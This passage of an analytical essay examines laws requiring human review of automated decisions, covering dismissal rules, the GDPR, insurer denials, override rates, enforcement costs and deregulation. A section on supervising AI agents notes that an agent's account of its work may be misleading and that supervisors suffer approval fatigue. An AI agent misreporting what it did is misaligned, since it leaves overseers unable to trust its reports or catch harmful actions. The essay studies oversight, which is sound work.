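| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate the decision if the employer relied primarily on software | $500 penalty per violation; action by public authorities | July 2027 |
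| California privacy regulations | Jobs, loans, housing, education, healthcare | Review the output with authority to change it, or hear appeals | Fines by the privacy regulator | January 2027 for automated decisions |
| Italy, Decree 179 | Final employment decisions, but not candidate selection | Decide with effective and autonomous power | Decision is void | October 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Suspension or termination of platform workers | Take the decision; review it on request | Correction or compensation; fines | December 2026, where national law exists |
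| California SB 1120 | Refusal of care on medical grounds | A competent clinician decides | Regulator's penalties; independent medical review | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | Adverse decisions by insurers' reviewing agents | Decide without an automated determination | Audits and enforcement by the insurance regulator | September 2025 |
| Italy, Law 132 | Intellectual professions | Do the prevailing part of the work | None specific to the article | October 2025 |
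| Illinois therapy law | Psychotherapy | Conduct the therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
| US train crew rule | Most trains | Be on board | Civil penalties | June 2024 |

The train and therapy rules preserve jobs most directly. Running twice as many trains takes about twice as many crew members, and better software doesn't change that ratio unless the law changes first.

SB 1120 reserves a task for doctors, but how much work that involves depends on the insurer. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year and its software approves 90% of them. A doctor has to decide the other 10,000. At ten minutes each, this takes 1,667 hours, roughly a full-time job. At one minute each, it takes 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The law prescribes what the doctor must consider but sets no minimum time. If the software gets better at finding grounds for approval, fewer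 requests will reach a doctor, and the work will shrink even at ten minutes each.

SB 947 may preserve little human work beyond signing off on a decision. The manager who corroborates the picker's dismissal probably already worked in the warehouse, and the review adds a few minutes to her day. Italy's decree requires more of the same manager but is also unlikely to create a job. Both laws let the retailer replace the picker with a robot, as long as a person makes the decision to dismiss her.

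Law 132 falls in between. It keeps work for the accounting profession, but if each accountant can handle ten times as many clients, the country will need far fewer accountants unless demand grows. Those who remain might have more influence because each would sign off on more accounts, but they would have less time to judge each one.

### What a breach costs the employer

Even a well-drafted duty has little effect if ignoring it costs little. Under SB 947, a breach carries a civil penalty of $500. Suppose a quick check of the scanner log costs the retailer $30 of a manager's time, and a proper inquiry, with an interview and a look at what the picker was carrying, costs $240. Considering only that penalty, the quick check is worth doing if the chance of being caught is above 6%, and the inquiry only if it is above 48%. Few employers will believe the chance is that high, so the penalty gives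 the retailer a reason to do a quick check and keep a record of it.

This calculation leaves out some costs. One dismissal might involve several violations, for example if the employer also fails to send a notice, and courts can award punitive damages and legal fees in actions by the authorities. But the dismissed picker can't sue for her lost wages. A second National Law Review article, written from the workers' side, describes this as the act's main weakness. She may be able to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek civil penalties on the state's behalf, but that would not replace her income. According to CalMatters, an earlier version let workers sue for damages, but the legislature removed the clause.

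In Italy, an employee whose dismissal is void usually gets her job back with her lost pay. If she earns €2,000 a month and wins after 18 months, the retailer owes around €36,000, less anything she earned elsewhere in that time. An inquiry that costs €240 per dismissal then pays for itself if it prevents one such defeat in every 150. The picker also has a strong reason to bring the case herself, whereas under SB 947 she mostly depends on an official with many other complaints to handle.

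Voidness works less well for other decisions. If a court annuls an automated performance rating, the employee doesn't necessarily get the bonus or promotion that a fair assessment would have brought. Annulment wouldn't help a rejected job applicant unless the court could order the employer to consider her again. A claim for money may be more useful in these cases. A federal bill in the US, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let individuals sue for actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, rising to $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated. A sum of that size would make it worthwhile for a lawyer to take the case of someone who can't prove what a fair decision would have been. The National Law Review describes the bill as unlikely to advance.

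None of these remedies guarantees that the picker keeps her job. After losing in court, the Italian retailer could probably have a manager reconsider the case properly and dismiss her again if there were good grounds. The risk that a decision will be void makes the employer have a person judge the case, but that person may still agree with the software.

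## What the required human does in practice

Laws that require human involvement mostly assume that a reviewer will notice and correct the machine's errors. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared that assumption with research on how people use algorithms. He collected 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

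Green mainly objects that people can't do what these policies require of them. Sometimes they trust the machine too much. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. But reviewers who disagree with the machine can also make things worse. American judges frequently overrule risk-scoring tools that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which has raised detention rates. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

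Green also argues that the promise of a human check helps governments adopt algorithms they should reject. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The court required judges to keep their discretion, and it upheld the sentence in the case before it because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about its errors and biases remain.

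As an alternative, Green proposes "institutional oversight", which puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and makes reliable predictions. If it planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also need experimental evidence that people can do so, first from tests with members of the public and then from tests with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could start. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council agrees.

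This would be a big improvement on assuming the reviewer is competent, though a reviewer who does well in a two-hour experiment may do much worse after two years in the job. Under Green's test, an agency could also mostly or completely automate a decision that needs little discretion if the algorithm has proved trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

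### Polish clerks and American doctors

In 2014, Poland introduced a program to profile unemployed people. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, its supporters said it would standardise assessments nationwide, after critics complained that clerks had too much discretion. A clerk interviewed the jobseeker at a computer, and an algorithm assigned her to one of three profiles, which determined what help she could apply for. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% were assigned to the first profile, 65% to the second and 33% to the third. People in the third profile had less chance of getting help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

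Clerks could change the profile but did so in less than 1% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. The clerks were therefore probably not endorsing the results they left unchanged.

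The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers. A clerk who had to fit a long story about a sick parent and a cancelled bus route into one of them could influence the profile before the computer calculated it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* makes a similar point, that staff needed a good deal of discretion to use a tool meant to reduce it. The clerks' power to override did not settle the complaints about the system. Jobseekers challenged their profiles under administrative law, the country's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, and the government eventually decided to scrap it.

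Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to report on how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. An algorithm called PxDx flagged tests and procedures that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

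At that speed, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 145 doctors for the two months. Cigna called the description of its process incorrect. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care, because the reviews take place after treatment.

The documents suggest that the cost of proper reviews had previously protected patients. Having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If each individual review had cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost nearly $3.6 million. A duty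 to review each claim properly would therefore have made the refusals unprofitable, and Cigna would have paid for the tests even if no doctor disagreed with the algorithm. Patients lost this protection when doctors signed refusals in batches, although the letters still had a doctor's name on them.

No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of a proposed class action to continue in its March 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their complaints about the algorithm, because Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had never handled their claims and they had no evidence to rebut it. According to Mondaq, the claim that Cigna had breached its duties to patients survived because their insurance plans promised that a medical director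 would decide what was medically necessary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients in several such lawsuits have struggled to prove that an algorithm was involved.

### Reading an override rate

Careful and careless review can produce the same override rate, as the example of Uber's risk team showed. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to know what share of the machine's errors the reviewer corrects and how many correct results she overturns.

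Suppose four benefit offices each use a program to decide 1,000 applications, and an employee reviews every result.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C | Office D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the program | 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong results that the reviewer corrects | 8 | 8 | 30 | 120 |
| Correct results that she changes | 2 | 2 | 120 | 30 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 15% | 15% |
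| Share of errors corrected | 80% | 4% | 15% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 194 | 290 | 110 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but the reviewer in office A corrects most of the program's errors and the reviewer in office B misses nearly all of them. Both offices would fail a rule that required reviewers to change at least 5% of results. Office C would pass, although its reviewer changes 15% of the wrong results and 15% of the correct ones. She can't tell them apart, and her office would make fewer mistakes without her review. Office D has the same override rate as office C, but its reviewer removes nearly half of the wrong decisions.

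To fill in such a table, someone has to find out which results were wrong. An office could give a sample of files to experienced staff who can't see the program's answer. But if the program is wrong in only 1% of cases, they would have to work through about 5,000 files to find 50 errors. It would take less time to slip 50 files with known errors into the reviewer's normal caseload and count how many she corrects. This would test her attention fairly well, but she might do better on planted errors than on real ones if the planted ones are too obvious.

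For some decisions, people don't agree on what counts as an error, and the accepted answer may change over time. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring, where it is unclear whether the employer's reviewer has to accept the software provider's idea of a fair result. They think that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that a reviewer relied too much on a machine. An expert would find this much easier to show when the decision depends on missed payments than when it depends on a candidate's "fit".

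### When professionals disagree with the machine

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that reviewers can override a machine very often and still fail to prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well their choices turned out.

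About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Their frequent disagreement also didn't cancel out the generic system's bias. Professionals who chose alone tended to favour women, whereas those with the generic system favoured men. The fair system's advice removed the gender gap but not the bias over nationality.

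Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

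The reviewers in the experiment saw six facts about each applicant, and the systems had seen the same facts, or fewer in the case of the fair one. Participants thought their strength was judging a person's specific situation and softer qualities, but the experiment gave them no chance to do this. The results are therefore most relevant to a reviewer who looks at the same data as the machine, as California's SB 947 allows, and less relevant to one who interviews the applicant.

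Other experiments suggest that the result of combining a person with a machine depends on which would do better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a loan officer predicts repayment correctly in 75% of cases and the machine in 85%, the two together might reach 80%. The combination tended to beat both when the person was the stronger partner, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks where people created something, such as text, showed gains.

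Most of these experiments used systems far weaker than those of 2026, so the averages are out of date. The pattern is more worrying for human-involvement laws than the averages, because a better machine is more often the stronger partner. If the pattern still holds, a law that requires a person to review every decision will tend to reduce accuracy more as machines improve, unless the reviewer contributes something other than a second prediction.

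### Giving the reviewer a better chance

Defenders of human review can reply that the reviewers who failed never had a fair chance. Cigna's doctors, however competent, could not have judged 50 claims in ten seconds. On this view, lawmakers should give reviewers time, training, independent evidence and real authority before deciding that human review doesn't work.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. A person who oversees a system must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, have control over her own actions and want to reduce the risk. Control over her actions includes being able to stay attentive, so a job too dull for anyone to concentrate on doesn't meet this condition. A Cigna doctor could presumably have refused to sign, but without the patient's file she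 didn't know enough, and the monthly scorecard of how fast she cleared cases gave her a reason not to learn more.

Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Staff there also consider the report made about the child, so they may have had information that the score didn't reflect. In the Cigna case, Nick van Terheyden, a patient who is also a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. A doctor from outside Cigna then read the records, found the test justified and reversed the refusal, though one case proves little about whether outside reviewers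 catch more errors.

The evidence on what helps is mixed. Asking people to make their own preliminary judgement before they see the machine's answer can improve the joint result. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations of the machine's output work surprisingly badly, though many policies recommend them. In several of the experiments Green reviews, explanations made people trust the machine more even when it was wrong. Reviewers at places like Cigna clearly need more time, but it won't help much if they spend it rereading the score.

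A reviewer also needs to know what to look for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for planning oversight and applies it to software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100%. It identifies the main risk as unfair discrimination, where the software rates applicants below their actual suitability. An employer who agrees could tell the reviewer to watch a sample of low-scoring interviews, perhaps starting with applicants who have strong accents. That instruction is more useful than telling her to make sure the scores are right, and close to the guidance the professionals in the Commission's experiment wanted.

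Green accepts that better design could improve oversight. Like Veale and colleagues, however, he doubts that staff can reliably check a machine that outperforms them. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system acceptable, and that their success would make it harder to argue against using the system.

His advice to improve or abandon any algorithm that needs frequent overrides seems too strict when the reviewer has information the algorithm lacked, such as the loan applicant's letter from the hospital.

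Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers too often add a person to make up for whatever a machine does badly, without asking how the two will work together. They want the law to regulate the person and machine as one system and to specify the person's role. That role might be to correct errors, take over in an emergency, treat applicants with dignity or slow decisions down. Each role needs different working conditions. An employee who must explain refusals respectfully needs time to talk to applicants, while one who corrects errors may do better with a good set of test cases. An employee whose role is to slow down Cigna's refusals could do so even if she agreed with all of them.

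### Who takes the blame

Having a person oversee an automated system also gives the organisation someone to blame, a problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone. She developed the idea from research on accidents with automated systems, such as the 2009 Air France crash. Green thinks human oversight policies spread the same problem through government by drawing attention away from the managers who chose the system and the vendors who built it.

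His clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The chief said the technology hadn't failed and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined, yet he had put the system's error rate at 96%. The detective should have done more before arresting anyone, but his superiors gave him a tool that was nearly always wrong.

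Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that help to divide the blame more fairly, and argue that the first three (power, knowledge and self-control) are together enough to make a person morally responsible. If a reviewer lacks any of these three, it makes more sense to punish the organisation that denied it to her than to punish her. If she has all three and still approves everything, it seems reasonable to hold her responsible. Some personal liability might even be useful, because a doctor who could lose her licence for signing refusals unread would have a strong reason to demand the files, and a good argument to put to an employer who wanted her to work faster. The same threat would be unfair to a clerk whose computer doesn't let her open the files.

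### Supervising AI agents

Reviewers of AI agents face a harder version of these problems. An agent may ask its user for permission as it works, so the person who wants the work done also has to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which users confirm so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. An agent also produces plans, reasoning and messages faster than anyone can read them, and its account of what it did may be misleading.

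Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take understandable shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues draw on other researchers' studies and users' own reports, and some of the evidence on current agents is still early. But it fits well with decades of research showing that operators of older automation lost skill and awareness as the machine took over more of the job.

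Better agents may make this worse. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. In a working week, its supervisor sees 499 harmless requests and one that she should refuse. If she approves everything, she will be right 99.8% of the time, and for weeks she may have no sign that anything is wrong. If the next version makes half as many harmful requests, she will see one only once a fortnight and get even less practice at recognising them. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers will train new agents on the approvals of tired users, which could teach the agents that harmful actions are acceptable.

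They recommend that developers build in pauses at important points and make it easier for supervisors to see what an agent is doing. They also recommend that employers rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill in the underlying work. A bank, for example, could have a loan officer assess every tenth application herself before she sees the machine's score. She would stay in practice, and the bank could compare her judgement with the machine's. If a full assessment takes 20 minutes and checking a scored file takes five, 100 applications would take her 650 minutes instead of 500. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 947 requires an employer to spend that extra time.

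## Costs, avoidance and repeal

The cost of careful review rises with the number of cases. Suppose an organisation uses software to decide one million cases a year, and the law requires a person to review each one. If each review takes ten minutes and a reviewer costs €40 an hour, the organisation needs about 167,000 hours of review a year. That is 104 full-time posts of 1,600 hours each and costs €6.7 million. If each review takes five seconds, the total falls to about 1,400 hours, which is less than one post and costs around €56,000.

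Thin review therefore saves about €6.6 million a year, and a person still signs every decision. Suppose the fine for it is €15 million, the AI Act's fixed maximum for breaches of the oversight duties. An organisation that cares only about money will then pay for proper reviews only if the yearly chance of a fine exceeds about 44% (€6.6 million divided by €15 million). Few fines are known under Article 22 of the GDPR, which suggests that the real chance is far lower, and most of those fines were much smaller than €15 million. The organisation could pay Hamburg's €492,000 fine every year and still keep €6.1 million of its saving.

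| Cases a year | Yearly saving from thin review | Yearly chance of a €15 million fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | €0.66 million | 4.4% |
| 1 million | €6.6 million | 44% |
| 10 million | €66 million | Even a certain fine is too small |

A fixed fine thus deters small organisations best, although they have the least to gain. The GDPR and the AI Act partly correct for this by linking the maximum fine for large companies to their turnover. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €60 million, which lowers the chance of a fine needed to deter it to 11%. A penalty for each case would also grow with volume. Since thin review saves about €6.60 per case, a €500 penalty would deter it if the authorities caught one case in 75, but they would have to prove a breach in each of those cases.

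### What the calculation leaves out

Proper review may benefit the organisation financially. If the software gets 2% of the million cases wrong and careful reviewers correct half of those errors, they make 10,000 corrections. The reviews then pay for themselves if each correction is worth about €660. A lender might earn that much from a good customer whom the software wrongly refused. A benefits office gains no money from paying a claimant it would otherwise have refused, so it has a stronger financial reason than a lender to make its reviews less thorough.

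The calculation also leaves out compensation claims, bad publicity and orders to stop using the system, all of which make cursory review riskier. The Austrian jobseeker program cost its owner around €2.5 million in lost work, even though the owner was not fined. Many managers will also obey a law even when breaking it would cost less.

Other omissions make thin review more attractive. Reviewers need training, supervision and office space, so they cost more than their wages. The organisation can also choose a review time between five seconds and ten minutes. A two-minute review costs 80% less than a ten-minute one and would be much easier to defend in court than a five-second one. It might even be good enough if the case is simple and software has gathered the relevant documents, which is one reason why a legal minimum time per case would be a crude solution.

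### Penalties in contracts

A contract can also give a company a reason to keep its human oversight effective. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a client who buys expert work produced largely by AI, with a human specialist who is supposed to step in if it goes wrong. The client can see that the provider has assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can catch mistakes. A provider can show that its specialist is capable by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, because a provider without a capable specialist would have to pay too often to make the same promise.

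The promised sum must be at least *v*/*θ*, where *v* is the value of the work and *θ* is the chance that the client can prove a failure. It must also be no more than the provider can pay, and no more than *mv*, where *m* is the largest multiple of the client's loss that courts will enforce. Bauer calculates the chance of proof as

*θ* = *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*).

Here *θ*₀ is the basic chance of proof, *ξ* measures how far the checking system shares an underlying AI model with the system that produced the work, and *κ* is the share of AI errors that such systems have in common. Suppose *θ*₀ is 80% and shared errors reduce it by a quarter, to 60%. For work worth €100,000, the provider must promise at least €167,000. If courts enforce promises only up to the actual loss, no promise is large enough, and clients can't distinguish real oversight from a pretence.

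Bauer's main addition is that *m* may itself depend on the market. English courts can enforce a penalty larger than the loss if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that they might recognise a working human fallback as such an interest, but only if clients are really buying one. Clients will buy one only if they expect courts to enforce a large enough promise. Leaving aside the limit on what providers can pay, *m* settles where

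*m* = 1 + *λF*(*m*),

with *λ* the most that courts would add to the actual loss, as a multiple of that loss, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* is enough. One solution is always *m* = 1, because no promise works at that level and courts see no interest to protect. If *λ* is large enough, a second stable solution appears at a higher multiple, with a tipping point between the two. Bauer puts the tipping point at 1.77 for England. If insurers stop covering AI work for long enough, providers can no longer afford large promises and the market may fall below it. Restoring the insurance would not by itself bring the higher multiple back.

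As with fines, the penalty must be at least as large as the amount at stake divided by the chance of proof. Bauer's point about shared models also matters to a regulator that uses AI to re-examine decisions. If its system has the same blind spots as the organisation's, it will miss some errors. If this lowered the regulator's chance of proving thin review from 80% to 60%, it would have to investigate 73% of organisations every year, instead of 55%, to reach the 44% chance of a fine.

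The model covers penalties that companies agree between themselves, so it is of little use for predicting how often regulators will act. Such penalties also don't help a rejected loan applicant, who has no contract with the software's provider. Bauer calibrated the numbers instead of estimating them from market data, and knows of no court that has recognised a human fallback as a legitimate interest. Bauer also discloses running a compliance firm. But contracts may matter more than usual for now, because authorities can't enforce the AI Act's oversight duties before December 2027.

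### Ways around a mandate

Cursory review is the simplest way to reduce the cost, and Cigna's refusal of claims in batches is an extreme example. A more defensible version has reviewers spend longer only on cases where the software's output is uncertain. If one in ten of the million cases gets ten minutes and the rest get five seconds, review costs about €0.7 million.

This might be a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it can treat groups differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to handle uncertain predictions under UK law. One hides them from the human decision-maker, who then decides unaided, and the other shows them with a yellow warning flag. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model gives a probability of 0% or 100% and rises to one at 50%. A threshold of 0.9 would select predictions with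 probabilities between about 32% and 68%.

People from groups with little credit history tend to receive more uncertain predictions. If the system hides those predictions, these applicants more often get a slower decision that depends on the individual loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues think this could be unlawful discrimination. They consider flagging the predictions legally safer, but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. Either design can also miss mistakes in predictions the software rates as certain. The loan applicant who fell behind on payments while in hospital might get a score that is clearly too low, and the software would not flag it.

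A second way to avoid the legal duty is to redesign the process so that the duty no longer applies. An employer could use software to summarise employees' records instead of recommending dismissals, or a bank could stop showing loan offers to people with low scores, so that they never apply and the bank never has to refuse them. The Article 29 Working Party thought that most targeted advertising falls below Article 22's threshold, so withholding the offers may well be lawful. The SCHUFA judgment closed one such loophole for credit agencies, and the European Commission's draft guidelines would close another for software split into modules.

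The organisation can also rely on an exception, such as consent. A lender might offer applicants an automated answer in ten seconds or a human decision in two weeks. If 95% of a million applicants choose the automated answer, people need to decide only 50,000 applications, which takes about five full-time staff at ten minutes per application. Whether the consent is valid depends on whether applicants have a real choice, and a deliberate delay would count against the lender. Many applicants would presumably choose the automated answer even if the human decision took only a day.

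Relocating is a less effective way to avoid the EU's main laws. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and the AI Act can cover foreign companies whose systems' output is used there. A firm can still move the review work to a country with lower wages. At €8 an hour, the 167,000 hours would cost €1.3 million, so a 9% chance of a €15 million fine would make proper review worthwhile. Cheaper reviewers abroad could therefore improve compliance, though they may know less about the applicant's circumstances, and the jobs would leave the country that passed the law. US state laws are easier to avoid, because an employer that dislikes California's rules on dismissal can create its next jobs in Nevada.

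### Changes in Brazil, Britain and Colorado

Lawmakers can also remove a duty of human review. Brazil's data protection law of 2018 originally gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions made solely by automated means. The government removed the reference to a natural person before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress passed a clause that would have restored it and let the regulator adjust the duty to a company's size and the amount of data it processed, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause. He argued in his veto message that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit. Brazilians can still request a review, but a company may let another program carry it out.

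The second program might help if it used different data or a better model. If it runs the same calculation, the applicant will get the same answer. She also can't persuade it to consider something its designers left out.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, with stricter limits for sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make their case, contest the result and, as before, obtain human intervention. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation can't avoid these safeguards by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

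For the organisation with a million cases, this makes most of the saving lawful. If 2% of the people affected ask for a human, it needs two staff to carry out 20,000 reviews, at a cost of about €133,000. It saves €6.5 million a year without risking a fine for superficial review. Supporters of the change can reasonably argue that the old rule encouraged organisations to put a reviewer's name on decisions that a machine had made. An organisation that is allowed to automate openly has less reason to hide it, and its customers are more likely to learn that they can appeal. But the other 980,000 people get no human assessment, and some of them will have had good grounds to ask for one.

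Colorado weakened its human review requirement before it took effect. The state's 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal harmful decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with human review where technically feasible. In May 2026, the state replaced the act with a law that requires human review only as far as is commercially reasonable. An order suspending enforcement added to the delay.

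Having a person read a file is nearly always technically feasible, but whether it is commercially reasonable depends on how much the file is worth to the company. A mortgage lender could hardly claim that ten minutes of an employee's time was too expensive. A firm that screens tenants for $20 each might say that a review would cost a third of its fee, although losing a flat can matter as much to the applicant as losing a mortgage. The new standard therefore protects people least where companies make large numbers of decisions that each bring in little money, which is also where they are most likely to automate.

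### The EU's proposal on Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let organisations rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

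The second change matters more in practice. A small bank currently struggles to use the contract exception, because an employee could easily review its few refusals. Under the Commission's wording, having an employee available would no longer be enough to rule out the exception.

The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They opposed a narrower definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. National governments were also sceptical of the package. The Council's first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. (EDRi is a network of digital rights groups.)

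Part of the proposal returned in April as a recital. The Council presidency considered the authorities' opinion when preparing its second draft and, at the request of several governments, kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. But the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the draft, also describes a new recital on the contract exception. Under this recital, an organisation would not have to show that the decision could be taken *only* by automated means. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't override it, so this is weaker than the Commission's version. The small bank could still cite it against anyone who argued that its idle loan officer could have made the decision.

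The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) both list the main changes to the GDPR, and neither mentions automated decisions. This suggests the governments did not return to the Commission's more radical version of Article 22, but it is unclear from their lists whether the April recital survived.

Parliament has yet to adopt a position but should do so in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Negotiations with the Council can then begin. According to the privacy group noyb, cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser digital rules, the centre-left has defended the current ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. In March 2026, EU leaders wanted to finish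 the package by the end of 2026. Lewis Silkin now gives the end of 2027 as the target, so Article 22 will probably stay as it is for at least another year.

### Where lawmakers are adding mandates

Lawmakers have loosened some requirements for human involvement but are still adding others. In 2026 California and Italy both adopted rules on dismissals, and EU governments were supposed to write the protections for platform workers into national law. The loosened rules, Article 22 and its Brazilian and British counterparts, cover automated decisions in nearly every industry, including those that companies make by the million. The new rules mostly concern employment, where decisions are rarer and unions can organise the people affected.

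The cost of review may help to explain this. An employer with 10,000 staff that dismisses 3% of them each year has 300 dismissals to review. Even if each review takes four hours, the total cost is €48,000 at the earlier hourly rate, less than one employee's full-time wages. An online lender that spent four hours on each of a million refusals would need 2,500 reviewers. A mandate that costs little also attracts less opposition. But cost can't fully explain the pattern, because California and Texas required that people make decisions to refuse medical care, and insurers make many thousands of those.

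If cost is the main pressure, general mandates will probably survive mostly as a right to appeal, and mandates for prior review will apply only to rare decisions with serious consequences. This would still protect people at important moments in their lives, but few people would remain in the routine work of banks and public offices.

### A duty to automate

Companies usually object to human review because it is expensive. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, objects that it can make people worse off. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) argues that people should sometimes have a right to demand a decision by AI, that organisations should have a duty to use AI when it outperforms people, and that the law should prohibit human intervention in some circumstances.

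Lobel thinks lawmakers judge machines by their failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. A fair comparison would cover accuracy, consistency, how many people each can serve, how well each can explain a decision, how easily someone can trace its mistakes, how it improves, and who is liable. A loan officer might do badly on several of these. The reason she gives for a refusal may not be her real one, and nobody can rerun her decision with only the applicant's sex changed. Lobel also argues that requiring a human at the end of the process may reinforce irrational fears of AI, because people will infer that the machine must be dangerous.

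One of her examples is a law that lets people clear old criminal records. Many eligible people never apply because the procedure is difficult. If the state's computers find and clear the records automatically, they get what the law entitles them to, and requiring a clerk to approve each one would only delay it. This is probably the best case for compulsory automation, since the decision benefits the person and requires little judgment.

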